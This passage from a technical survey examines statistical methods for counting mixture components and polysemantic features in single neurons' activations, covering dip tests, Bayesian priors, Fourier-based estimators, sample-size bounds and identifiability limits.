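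The procedure provides this guarantee but has low power. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, the bound held in every run, more often than the guaranteed 95 percent. With ten heavily overlapping components and 10,000 observations in each half, the bound equalled the true number of components in at most 7 percent of runs. The bound was two for the penguin data and four for the cell data. If the significance level shrinks as n grows, for example as 1/n, the procedure gives a consistent estimate of k.

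### Counting peaks

The methods so far assume normal components. Counting peaks, or modes, does not require assuming a component shape or specifying a value for σ or the smallest weight.

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of activations at or below each value. For a distribution with one peak, this curve bends upwards before the peak and downwards after it. *Z-Dip* (2025) defines the dip as the largest vertical gap between the sample's curve and the closest curve of a single-peaked distribution. *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (2023) notes that the calculation takes time proportional to the number of activations once they are sorted, which makes it practical for a whole layer of neurons. The p-values come from tables of simulated dips.

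A single dip test distinguishes one peak from several but doesn't count the peaks. *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections* (2018) extends the dip to measure the distance to the closest distribution with at most N peaks, so a researcher can raise N step by step.

Silverman's 1981 bandwidth test counts peaks by smoothing the data. It replaces every activation with a small normal curve of width h and adds the curves together. A small h leaves many accidental peaks, and a larger h merges them. The critical bandwidth for k is the smallest h that leaves at most k peaks. If it is unusually large, the data probably have more than k peaks, because only heavy smoothing could hide the others. To check whether it is unusually large, one simulates datasets from the smoothed curve and counts how often they show more than k peaks at the same h. For two equally common normal components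 with standard deviation σ and means separated by Δ, the peaks merge at h = √(Δ²/4 − σ²) in a very large sample. That is 1.12σ when Δ is 3σ, and zero when Δ is 2σ.

A mixture of two normal components with the same standard deviation σ has only one peak when their means are 2σ apart. Peak counts are therefore not consistent estimates of the number of components, k. At best they give the number of modes, which cannot exceed k for normal components with a common variance.

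The dip test can also miss sparse features. If a feature fires on a share p of inputs and its cluster is far from zero, the dip is only about p/2. For p = 0.01 that is about 0.005, and samples of 10,000 activations from a single-peaked distribution can have dips almost that large by chance. A likelihood method would easily detect such a cluster, which contains about 100 activations far from all the others.

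*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) compares the dip test with BIC on the same generated data, some from a graded response and some from a switch between two states. The dip test gave no false alarms in 12,000 graded datasets but detected only 18 of 600 two-state ones. Using BIC to choose between one and two normal components detected 412 of the 600, but it also selected two components in 5,577 of the graded datasets, all generated with skew or with differences between test items. Graded features also skew a neuron's activations, so a second component in a BIC fit is weak evidence of a second cluster.

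### Putting probabilities on k

Bayesian methods treat k as one more unknown. They start from a prior, which gives each possible k a probability before any data, and return a posterior, which gives the probabilities afterwards:

P(k | data) ∝ P(k) × P(data | k)

The last factor, the marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over all the means, weights and variances that the prior allows, instead of using only the best ones. This average already penalizes complexity, because a larger mixture spreads its prior over many parameter values that fit badly. BIC approximates −2 times the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The exact average is hard to calculate, so researchers estimate it by random sampling or use algorithms that add and remove components as they sample.

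The estimated number of components can depend heavily on the prior. Celeux and colleagues calculated marginal likelihoods for three standard datasets. For two of them, the values for three and four components were almost equal, with logarithms of −198.2 and −198.3 in one case and −74.2 and −74.3 in the other. For the remaining dataset, five and six components tied. A Poisson prior with mean 1 on k − 1 makes three components three times as probable as four before any data are seen, and five components five times as probable as six. That prior therefore determined the choice in all three datasets, favouring the smaller number.

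The prior on the mixing weights also matters. Celeux and colleagues fitted four components to the second dataset, which records enzyme activity. A prior that favours even weights split the largest component in two, while a prior that allows very uneven weights added a component with a weight of 0.012 at the upper end. Both densities were close to that of the three-component fit. A prior that allows very uneven weights is more natural for a neuron with sparse features, since rare features produce components with small weights.

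If the prior covers every positive k and the assumed component shape is exactly right, the posterior is known to concentrate on the true number of components as n grows. *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) reviews this result and shows that the guarantee no longer holds if the shape is even slightly wrong. Neither σ nor the smallest weight has to be known, but both need priors.

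A Dirichlet process avoids choosing k by allowing infinitely many components. One way to generate its weights is to break a random fraction off a stick of length 1 for the first component, then a random fraction off the remainder for the second, and so on. Most of the weight ends up on a few components, and a concentration parameter controls how many. The estimate is the number of components with at least one observation. When the concentration parameter is 1, the expected number under the prior is about 10 for 10,000 activations and about 12 for 100,000. It keeps growing with n, even if the true number is fixed. Miller and Harrison proved, as Cai and colleagues recount, that the number of components inferred in typical uses of Dirichlet process mixtures does not converge to the true number, even when the component shape is right. A Dirichlet process can still describe a density well, but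 a finite mixture with a prior on k is safer for counting.

### Counting components with a Fourier transform

Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation of One-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture Models*, estimate k without fitting any mixture. Their method applies to normal components that share a known σ. It uses the characteristic function, which is the average of e^{itz} over the distribution of z, where t is a frequency and i is the square root of −1. For a mixture with means μⱼ and weights πⱼ, the characteristic function is

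e^{−σ²t²/2} × (π₁e^{iμ₁t} + … + π_k e^{iμ_k t})

The first factor comes from the noise and the bracket from the components. The method has four steps:

1. Average e^{itz} over the recorded activations, at 2L + 1 evenly spaced frequencies between −f and f. Here L is any number known to be at least k.
2. Divide out the noise factor, which leaves an estimate y(t) of the bracket at each frequency.
3. Arrange the estimates y₀, y₁, …, y_{2L} in a Hankel matrix. Its first row is y₀ to y_L, and each later row starts one value further along.
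4. Calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much independent structure it contains, and count those above a threshold.

With a single component, each step between evenly spaced frequencies multiplies y by the same number. Every row of the matrix is then a multiple of the row above, so the matrix has rank 1. A second component with a different mean adds another rank-1 matrix with a different multiplier, which raises the rank to 2, so the rank counts the components.

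For example, take two equally common components with means −1 and 1, and σ = 1. The bracket is then cos t. With L = 2, Liu and Zhang's formula sets f to √2, and the matrix without sampling error is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

The second row is not a multiple of the first, so the rank is at least 2. The third row is 1.52 times the second row, minus the first, so the rank is exactly 2. The singular values are 2.16, 0.84 and 0, and the two nonzero ones correspond to the two components. A single component at zero would give a matrix of ones, with singular values 3, 0 and 0.

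With real data, the singular values that should be zero become small positive numbers. For 1,000 activations, the averages in step 1 have errors of about 0.03, and dividing out the noise factor multiplies the error at the highest frequency by 2.7. A second singular value of 0.84 is easy to distinguish from these errors, but if the means were −0.25 and 0.25, it would be only 0.06, which is too small to detect reliably.

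Liu and Zhang prove that the method returns the true k with high probability if the sample is large enough for the separation between components. However, the threshold in the proof depends on the smallest mixing weight, the separation and k itself, so they also propose a version that needs no threshold. This version finds the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, but it has no such guarantee.

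Simulations compared the ratio version with AIC and BIC on mixtures of two, three and four equally common components. Each case used 2,000 random combinations of sample size (1,000 to 100,000) and separation (0.2σ to 3σ). The Fourier method succeeded more often, especially with small samples, and was much faster because it processes the activations only once. The test favoured it in some ways, because L and f were set from the true k and the simulated components had exactly the known variance that the method requires.

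That last requirement is hard to meet for neurons, because the width of a cluster includes interference from weak features as well as noise. Suppose a neuron has only one normal component, but a researcher underestimates its σ by 20 percent. With L = 2 and unlimited data, the singular values are 2.55, 0.43 and 0.02. The largest ratio is between the second and the third, so the method treats the unexplained variance as a second mean and reports two components.

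*Model Selection and Parameter Estimation for Multidimensional Gaussian Mixture Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to several dimensions, so it could in principle count clusters in a whole layer's activation vectors. The amount of computation grows in proportion to both n and d, but the multidimensional method requires the full covariance matrix of the noise.

### Applications to single neurons

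Very few researchers have applied any of these methods to the activations of individual neurons. The most direct attempt is in *DPMI*, where Gupta and Kumar fit a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions to each neuron's activations. Their index combines the number of components with a measure of how much the components differ.

On a toy benchmark where the true degree of polysemanticity was known, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with it and outperformed seven alternatives. On a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, for which an independent Fourier analysis provides a reference, the correlation was 0.255. This is statistically significant but corresponds to only about 6.5 percent of the variation in ranks. Across six architectures, neurons in language models scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than neurons in vision models.

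These results concern how neurons rank, not how many features each one encodes. An index could rank neurons perfectly even if every component count were off by a factor of three. Because the index combines the count with the separation, a few distinct components can score the same as many overlapping ones. Replacing the Dirichlet process with something simpler lowered the toy correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045, so most of the index's performance in the toy setting does not depend on that prior.

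Other work on neurons uses clusters but doesn't estimate their number from the distribution of activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a neuron's activation distributions for different languages and always divides the languages into two groups. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, cluster a neuron's activations into ranges to explain each range separately. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) chooses a number of clusters for each neuron, from two to five, but it clusters the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly.

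Studies of sparse autoencoders provide related evidence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that the activation distributions of latents often have several modes, especially in early layers, but gives no counts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses BIC to count clusters in the directions of a latent's effects on the rest of the network. It accepts a BIC result only if every cluster has a weight of at least 0.10 and the fit passes checks for concentration and stability. Even then, it treats several clusters as evidence of several kinds of effect, which need not correspond to several meanings. A minimum weight of 0.10 would be too strict for counting a neuron's features, because it would exclude every feature that fires on fewer than a tenth of inputs.

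## How separation and sample size limit the estimate

How well any method can count components depends on the separation Δ, the noise level σ, the number of inputs n and the mixing weight of the rarest component. The requirements are quite different for seeing two peaks in a histogram, assigning each activation to its component, and detecting that a second component exists.

### Peaks, assignments and detection

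When two normal components have equal weights, the same standard deviation σ, and means a distance Δ apart, the curvature of the mixture density halfway between the means has the same sign as (Δ/2σ)² − 1. If Δ is less than 2σ, the curvature is negative and the midpoint is the top of a single peak, while if Δ is more than 2σ, the midpoint is a dip between two peaks. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) gives a short proof that the density has exactly two peaks in the second case. The number of peaks is a property of the density itself, so more data can't produce a second peak when Δ is less than 2σ.

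The 2σ rule applies only to equal weights. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, point out that weights near 0 or 1 tend to suppress the second peak. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for two peaks, that the smaller weight times exp(Δ²/8σ²) be at least 1. For a weight of 0.01, that means a separation of at least 6.1σ. The exact threshold is lower. Setting the derivative of the density to zero gives 3.3σ for a weight of 0.1, 4.1σ for 0.01 and 4.7σ for 0.001.

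*Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) recounts the rule that a normal mixture never has more peaks than components. The rule holds only in one dimension, so it doesn't apply to a whole layer's activation vectors. Ray and Lindsay construct a two-component normal mixture with three peaks in two dimensions, and another with four peaks in three dimensions. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) includes a three-component mixture with four peaks in two dimensions.

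Assigning activations to components is harder than seeing two peaks. For components of equal weight, the best rule splits them at the midpoint between the means. It misassigns 16 percent of activations when the means are 2σ apart, 2.3 percent at 4σ and 0.13 percent at 6σ. Collecting more inputs doesn't lower these rates, and it makes assigning every activation correctly less likely. The expected number of mistakes falls below one at about 7.4σ for 10,000 inputs and at about 9.5σ for a million.

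Detection has no such threshold. Wu and Yang (2018), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments*, argue that clustering relies on separation, but that estimating the parameters, including the number of components, should not. If the components really are normal, a mixture of two differs from a single normal distribution however close they are, so detection is limited by the number of inputs needed to see the difference.

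### Detecting a second component

Suppose the two components have weights w and 1 − w, and that σ is known. A single normal distribution can match the mixture's mean, but the mixture's variance is larger by w(1 − w)Δ². For small Δ, the mixture's density divided by that of the single normal is about

1 + [w(1 − w)Δ² / 2σ²] × (x² − 1)

where x is the distance from the mean in units of σ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how different the two distributions are. It is the average amount by which each activation's log-likelihood is higher under the true mixture than under the single normal. For small differences, D is half the mean square of the second term above. Since x² − 1 has a mean square of 2,

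D ≈ w²(1 − w)²Δ⁴ / 4σ⁴ = 4w²(1 − w)²(Δ/2σ)⁴

The total evidence from n activations is nD. Liu and Zhang prove that this limits every test, including those that don't use likelihood. A test can report a second component that doesn't exist or miss one that does. When Δ is small and nD is below one half, the worst-case probabilities of these two errors add up to at least one half. At a separation of 0.5σ, no test can therefore reliably detect a second component with fewer than about 500 inputs if the weights are equal, or about 300,000 if w = 0.01.

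Those are minimums. The table shows how many inputs it takes for the expected rise in log-likelihood to reach 10, which would satisfy BIC for samples of up to about 22,000. It uses exact divergences instead of the approximation.

| Separation | w = 0.5, σ known | w = 0.5, σ unknown | w = 0.01, σ known | w = 0.01, σ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 11,000 | 10 million | 6 million | 78 million |
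| 1σ | 740 | 67,000 | 300,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2σ | 61 | 1,000 | 8,700 | 13,000 |
| 4σ | 7 | 58 | 320 | 390 |

Rarity matters most at small separations, where the required number of inputs grows as 1/w². At large separations, each activation from the rare component is easy to recognise, so the number grows only as about 1/w. At 4σ, the 320 inputs in the table would contain about three such activations. The approximation for D uses only the variance, so it leaves out the long tail that a rare component creates. For w = 0.01 and a separation of 2σ, it gives a requirement of 26,000 inputs instead of 8,700.

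### Why an unknown σ makes detection harder

When σ is known, much of the evidence for a close second component is that the activations vary more than σ allows. When σ is unknown, a single normal distribution with a larger σ explains the extra variance just as well, so the evidence has to come from the distribution's shape. If the weights are unequal, the first sign is skewness, and D falls as Δ⁶ instead of Δ⁴. If they are equal, there is no skewness and D falls as Δ⁸, so not knowing σ multiplies the required sample size by about 90 at a separation of 1σ.

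Wu and Yang trace the problem to a property of the normal distribution. Adding independent normal noise to a normally distributed quantity gives another normal distribution, so part of the noise can equally well be described as a spread in the means. Several components can imitate such a spread closely. For example, three evenly spaced components with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 match a single, wider normal distribution up to the fifth moment. (The moment of order j is the average of the jth power.)

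An independent measurement of σ would have to be very accurate to help. A component with weight 0.01 at a separation of 1σ raises the variance by 1 percent, which looks the same as underestimating σ by half a percent.

Components with different, unknown widths are even harder to estimate. Liu and Zhang cite a result by Hardt and Price for mixtures of two such components. In the worst case, estimating the parameters to within an error ε takes on the order of ε⁻¹² samples, so halving the error takes about 4,096 times as many. If the components are separated by about the standard deviation of the whole mixture, the number of samples needed drops to the order of ε⁻², and halving the error takes only about four times as many.

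### Three or more components close together

The number of inputs needed rises steeply when several components lie close together. Liu and Zhang consider distinguishing k components from k − 1 when σ is known and all k means lie within a few multiples of Δ, measured in units of σ. For fixed k and weights, they prove that this requires about Δ^−(4k−4) samples. They also prove that their Fourier method succeeds with about w_min^−2 Δ^−(4k−4) samples, where w_min is the smallest mixing weight, so both bounds depend on Δ in the same way.

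The exponent comes from matching moments. A mixture of k − 1 components has k − 1 means and k − 2 free weights. Adjusting these 2k − 3 numbers can match the first 2k − 3 moments of the larger mixture, so the lowest-order moment that can differ has order 2k − 2. For means within a few Δ of each other, that difference is proportional to Δ^(2k−2). The divergence depends on the square of the difference, Δ^(4k−4), and the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the divergence.

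For example, take three equally common components with means −Δ, 0 and Δ. Two equally common components at −0.82Δ and 0.82Δ have the same mean, variance and third moment, but the fourth moment of the means is 0.67Δ⁴ for three components and 0.44Δ⁴ for two. For small Δ, this gives D ≈ Δ⁸/(972σ⁸). At a separation of 0.5σ, an expected rise of 10 in the log-likelihood would take several million inputs, compared with 11,000 to tell two equal components from one.

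Halving the separation Δ multiplies the required sample size by 16 for two components, 256 for three and 65,536 for five. Increasing the sample size therefore lowers the smallest detectable separation only slowly, especially when there are more components. With a billion inputs and σ known, the same approximation gives a limit of about 0.03σ for two equally common components and 0.24σ for three. For five it gives 0.6σ, but the true limit is higher because the approximation overstates the evidence at separations that large.

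These exponents apply only when all the components are close together. Liu and Zhang show that if only one pair is close and the other means are well separated, about Δ⁻⁴ samples are needed, however many components there are. If r components form a close cluster, Δ^(−4(r−1)) samples are enough, because the distant components can be identified separately, leaving a smaller counting problem inside the cluster. For a neuron with five components, two of them close together, halving the gap between those two therefore multiplies the number of inputs needed by 16, compared with 65,536 if all five were close and their gaps were halved.

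The bounds describe how the required sample size grows and shouldn't be used to choose one. For two equally common components separated by 1σ, Liu and Zhang's formula requires more than about 160 million samples to guarantee the right count with 95 percent confidence, while the likelihood requirement in the table above is 740. In Liu and Zhang's simulations, the boundary between success and failure broadly followed the predicted slope.

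### Estimating the means, and fitting too many

Locating the components can take even more data than counting them. Wu and Yang measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the fitted weights would have to move to match the true ones. When the components can be arbitrarily close, the best possible worst-case error shrinks as n^−1/(4k−2) if σ is known and as n^−1/(4k) if it isn't. For k = 5, halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many samples if σ is known and about a million times as many if it isn't. The error shrinks faster if the components fall into well-separated groups.

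For mixtures with very many components, such as those produced by many independent features, the worst-case error shrinks only as log log n/log n, where n is the number of samples. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.19 for a million samples and 0.12 for a trillion.

The density is much easier to estimate than the component means. For a fixed number of components, Wu and Yang's method estimates the density from n samples with an error of order 1/√n, even when the means are poorly determined. A fitted mixture can therefore match a neuron's histogram almost perfectly even when its component means are wrong.

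When k is unknown, a common approach is to fit more components than seem necessary and check their fitted positions. The spare components make the estimates less precise. Two fitted components close together are weak evidence of two real ones, because they can sit at a small distance δ on either side of one true component. Their effects on the mean then cancel, leaving only extra variance of about δ². Sampling error hides a discrepancy of about 1/√n, so δ can be as large as about n^−1/4 without being detected. With 10,000 inputs that is 0.1σ, ignoring constants, whereas the mean of a single well-separated component would have an error of about 0.01σ.

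*On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves that maximum-likelihood fits with too many components achieve this n^−1/4 rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the true mixture is fixed. The worst case among mixtures close to the true one is slower. Liu and Zhang cite a rate of n^−1/(4(m−k)+2) for a fit with up to m components when the true number is k. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many samples with the correct number of components, 64 times as many with one spare component, and 1,024 times as many with two.

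### How the arrangement of the means matters

Nguyen, Le and colleagues also show how the error depends on how the means are arranged. Their results apply in any number of dimensions but assume that the components share a known covariance. The table gives their bounds on the error of a maximum-likelihood fit, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on dimension.

| Arrangement of the k means | Correct number fitted | Too many fitted |
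|---|---|---|
| One tight cluster | Δ^−(2k−1) n^−1/2 | Δ^−(k−1) n^−1/4 |
| Several tight clusters, the largest with r means | Δ^−(2r−1) n^−1/2 | Δ^−(r−1) n^−1/4 |
| No assumption | Δ^−(4k−3) n^−1/2 | Δ^−(2k−3/2) n^−1/4 |

As in the counting problem, the size of the largest cluster matters more than the total number of components. With six components and a fit that has the correct number, halving Δ multiplies the error bound by 2,048 if the components form one tight cluster, but only by eight if they form three well-separated pairs. The last row covers every possible arrangement, so the error for a particular mixture may be much smaller.

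When the fit has the correct number of components, all three bounds in the middle column have an extra factor of 1/w_min, where w_min is the weight of the rarest component. This factor disappears once the sample is large enough to place every fitted mean near its true value, but the sample size that Nguyen, Le and colleagues give for this grows as w_min^−4, which is a factor of 100 million when w_min is 0.01.

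When the fit has too many components, w_min doesn't appear in the bounds. But a fit with a small error can still miss a rare feature entirely, because the measure of error gives little weight to rare components. For example, missing a component with weight 0.01 at a distance of 1σ adds only 0.1σ to the error.

### More than one dimension

Recording a whole layer instead of one neuron doesn't remove the steep dependence on Δ, because the means might all lie on one line, and then the other dimensions add nothing. Liu and Zhang use such an arrangement to prove that Δ^−(4k−4) samples are still necessary in any number of dimensions. The guarantee for their multidimensional method requires about w_min^−4 Δ^−(8k−8) samples, and closing the gap between the two bounds is an open problem.

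The extra dimensions can still help a great deal, because a single neuron often captures only a small part of the separation. If two means are Δ apart in a layer of width d, their typical separation along a random direction is about Δ/√d. The number of inputs needed for a close pair grows as Δ⁻⁴, so projecting onto a random direction multiplies it by about d². Using the whole layer avoids that increase, but the direction of the separation is unknown, which multiplies the number by about d, judging by a rate that Nguyen, Le and colleagues quote from earlier work. With d = 1,000, recording the whole layer would then take about a thousandth as many inputs as recording one arbitrary direction. The advantage disappears if the neuron lines up with the separation.

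Some multidimensional methods avoid these steep exponents but can't handle superposition. Qing (2026), in *Fast estimation of Gaussian mixture components via centering and singular value thresholding*, subtracts the average from the data, counts the singular values larger than noise alone would produce, and adds one. The method processed ten million samples in 100 dimensions within a minute. Its guarantee requires linearly independent means, so it covers at most as many components as dimensions. The pentagon has six clusters in two dimensions, where the method can report at most three.

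Qing describes this limit as fundamental, but it applies only to methods that use the rank of the data matrix. Liu and Zhang, for example, count several components in one dimension. The guarantee also requires large separations when some components are rare. When n is much larger than the dimension, Δ must be at least roughly 2.8σ/√w_min, or 28σ for a smallest weight of 0.01, and collecting more data doesn't lower this threshold.

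In *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures with more groups than dimensions*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) study the case that superposition creates. They assume K groups of similar size with randomly placed means in d dimensions, and ask when an efficient algorithm can cluster the data. They analyse methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. These methods match the best known efficient algorithms on many problems, and their failure is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem is computationally hard. A standard version of the conjecture behind this reasoning was recently disproved.

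For example, suppose there are 10,000 groups in 1,000 dimensions. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, simple distance-based methods work once Δ is about 5.6σ. With unlimited computing power, about a million samples would be enough to cluster at a separation of about 3σ. At separations that small, Carpentier and Verzelen's formula for low-degree methods gives about three trillion samples. Their result is about clustering, and counting the groups could be easier.

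### Rare features on one neuron

These limits are severe for a typical feature on a typical neuron. In the earlier example, a layer has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and each feature is active on 0.1 percent of inputs. Along a feature's own direction, its cluster is about ten standard deviations from zero, and a sample of 3,000 inputs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one on which the feature is active. On a randomly oriented neuron, however, the same feature has a weight of about 0.03, while interference from the other features has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the separation is only 0.3σ. Even if the interference were exactly normal, an expected rise of 10 in the log-likelihood would take about 4 billion inputs with σ known and 120 billion with σ unknown.

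Only features with unusually large weights on the neuron are therefore likely to be detectable from its activations. When σ is unknown, detecting a feature that is active on 1 percent of inputs takes roughly 10,000 samples at a separation of 2σ and about a million at 1σ. Neighbouring words in a text tend to produce related activations, so even more words would have to be recorded.

Independent features also make estimation harder because some combinations of them are extremely rare. If three features are each active on 1 percent of inputs, the rarest component, with all three active, has a weight of one in a million, so the factor w_min^−2 in Liu and Zhang's upper bound is a trillion. A method can count only the components that are common enough and far enough apart to detect with the available sample, so its estimate of k will usually be too low.

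Recording more activations is easy, and a billion inputs is feasible for many models. With that many inputs, random error in the estimated density is on the order of 0.003 percent, so even slight departures from the assumed normal shape can be mistaken for extra components.

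## When the activation distribution does not determine the number of features

Suppose a researcher has unlimited data and knows a neuron's activation distribution exactly. Under fairly mild assumptions, they can determine the number of components k from this distribution, but usually not the number of features M. M is then not identifiable, meaning that models with different values of M can produce the same distribution.

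### Finite normal mixtures are unique

Teicher (1963) proved in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* that two finite mixtures of normal distributions have the same density only if they have the same components with the same weights. The components can be listed in any order, but Green argues that this is a side effect of the notation, not a failure of identifiability.

The result follows from comparing the tails. Suppose two finite normal mixtures have the same density. Far enough to the right, the component with the largest standard deviation contributes more density than all the others combined. If several components tie for the largest standard deviation, the one with the largest mean does. That component must therefore appear in both mixtures with the same weight. Subtracting it from both and repeating the argument matches the remaining components one by one.

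*A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (Yakowitz, 1969) restates Yakowitz and Spragins's result that finite mixtures of a family are identifiable if and only if the family is linearly independent, meaning that no member is a weighted sum of finitely many others, even with negative weights allowed. Normal distributions in any number of dimensions satisfy this condition, as do shifted copies of any fixed one-dimensional shape. A neuron's components therefore don't need to be bell-shaped, as long as they share a known shape.

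Uniform distributions fail the condition. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 is also an equal mixture of uniform distributions from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1. A flat stretch in a neuron's histogram, which a graded feature can produce, could therefore consist of any number of uniform components.

### The same components from different features

For on-off features with normal noise, unlimited data determine k, the component means and the mixing weights, but not which features produced the components. The table compares a neuron that receives two independent features, each active on 10 percent of inputs, with one that receives three features that are never active together.

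| Level | Two independent features, weights 1 and 2 | Three exclusive features, weights 1, 2 and 3 | Mixing weight in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither on | None on | 0.81 |
| 1 | Only the feature with weight 1 | The feature with weight 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Only the feature with weight 2 | The feature with weight 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Both on | The feature with weight 3 | 0.01 |

With the same noise, the two neurons have identical activation distributions, so no method that uses only the activation values can tell them apart, whatever the sample size.

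The mixing weights give some evidence for two features. Multiplying the weights for levels 0 and 3 gives 0.0081, and so does multiplying those for levels 1 and 2. Two independent features always produce this equality, while three exclusive features would produce it only by coincidence, so a researcher might reasonably prefer the two-feature explanation. But the absence of this equality wouldn't rule out two features, because features in text are often correlated, and two correlated features would usually break it.

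Explanations with more than three features can also fit the same distribution. The exclusive feature with weight 1 could be two exclusive features, each with weight 1 and active on 4.5 percent of inputs. One might respond to terriers and the other to all other dogs. Repeating the split gives any larger M without changing the distribution.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, analyze this kind of ambiguity in general. They model the properties that a network represents as hidden variables that generate its activations, and show that two such models can have the same activation distribution but give different probabilities for the hidden variables behind a given activation. In their example, an activation takes the value u on half of inputs and v on the other half. One model has two equally common hidden states, one that always produces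 u and one that always produces v. The other has a state that occurs on three quarters of inputs and produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, and a rarer state that always produces v. When the activation is v, the hidden state is certain under the first model, but the two states are equally likely under the second. Getting a unique answer requires restricting how the hidden variables are distributed and how they produce activations.

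### Many rare features look like fewer common ones

Even if we assume the features are independent, their number can be impossible to estimate in practice. Suppose M independent on-off features have the same weight and the same firing probability p. The neuron's level is then the weight times the number of active features, which follows a binomial distribution. When p is small, this distribution is close to a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of active features, s = Mp. The table shows four cases with s = 1.

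| Features | p | None active | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.194 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Poisson limit | | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

Suppose we replace one feature that fires on 1 percent of inputs with two independent features of the same weight that each fire on 0.5 percent. The neuron behaves differently only when both fire together, which happens on one input in 40,000. This works even when weights differ across features, so splitting every rare feature in two doubles M but barely changes the distribution.

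The binomial distributions do differ slightly, so in principle the exact distribution still gives M. The number of active features has mean Mp and variance Mp(1 − p), and therefore

M = mean² / (mean − variance)

With 100 features at p = 0.01, the denominator is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Its standard error in a sample of 10,000 inputs is about 0.014. Overestimating the denominator by one standard error gives an estimate of about 41 features, while underestimating it by the same amount makes it negative. About a quarter of samples would give a negative count. This is a well-known difficulty with estimating the number of trials in a binomial distribution when the probability is also unknown.

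Likelihood methods have the same problem. If a neuron has no noise and every feature has the same known weight, distinguishing M features from 2M with an expected log-likelihood gain of 10 takes about 160/p² inputs, where p is each feature's firing probability if there are M. That is 400,000 inputs at p = 0.02 and 160 million at p = 0.001.

Small changes in the firing rate distort the estimate even more, and extra data don't help. Suppose that the 100 features each fire with probability 0.009 on half of inputs and 0.011 on the other half, perhaps because half of the text covers a different subject. The mean is still 1, but the variation in rates raises the variance to 0.9999. With unlimited data, the formula then returns 10,000 features.

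Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, study the related ecological problem of estimating how many species exist from those seen in a sample. They prove that an upper confidence limit on the number of species often has to be infinite to achieve its stated coverage. Part of the proof uses the fact that binomial and Poisson distributions can be close, and the same reasoning applies to a neuron. With 100 equally weighted features at p = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, any valid 95 percent upper limit on M would have to be infinite in about two thirds of samples.

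Mao and Lindsay also quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that we can usually put only a lower bound on the number of species, because there could nearly always be a great many extremely rare ones. The same is true of features. If a neuron encoded 1,000 additional features, each active on one input in a hundred million, a sample of 10,000 inputs would have a 90 percent chance of containing none of them.

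### Data can support "at least" but not "at most"

All of this assumes that the shape of the components is known. Without any assumption about their shape, k has no meaning. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (2018) shows this by cutting the range of the data into k pieces and treating the part of the distribution in each piece as a component. This works for every distribution, every k and every choice of cuts, so knowing k in advance doesn't make the components unique.

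The number of peaks in a distribution is defined without assuming a component shape, but data can generally establish only a lower bound on it. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that data can support a statement such as "the distribution has at least three peaks" with 95 percent confidence and no assumption about the distribution's shape, but generally can't support "at most three". The same holds for the number of terms in a model, including the number of components once a component family has been chosen.

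The split-data likelihood test has the same limit for the same reason. An extra peak or component can be too small to detect in a sample. Removing a large peak, however, changes the distribution enough to be detectable with enough data.

Donoho's procedure for finding the lower bound reports the smallest number of peaks or components in any distribution compatible with the sample. Compatible distributions can be defined as those whose cumulative curves stay within about 1.36/√n of the sample's curve everywhere, where n is the number of observations. With 95 percent confidence, the true distribution is among them, in which case its count can't be lower than the reported minimum.

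For 10,000 inputs, the band extends 0.0136 in each direction. Deleting a component with weight 0.01 moves the cumulative curve by at most 0.01, so a feature active on 1 percent of inputs can easily go uncounted, even if its cluster is far from the others. The split-data test is more sensitive to a distant cluster because it assumes a shape for the components.

Devroye and Lugosi (2002) showed that a procedure can tell distributions with one peak from those with several, in the sense that it makes only finitely many mistakes as data accumulate. This is compatible with Donoho's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because nobody can tell from the data when the last mistake has happened. A researcher with a fixed sample still has no valid upper limit on the number of peaks.

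### A wide component is also many narrow ones

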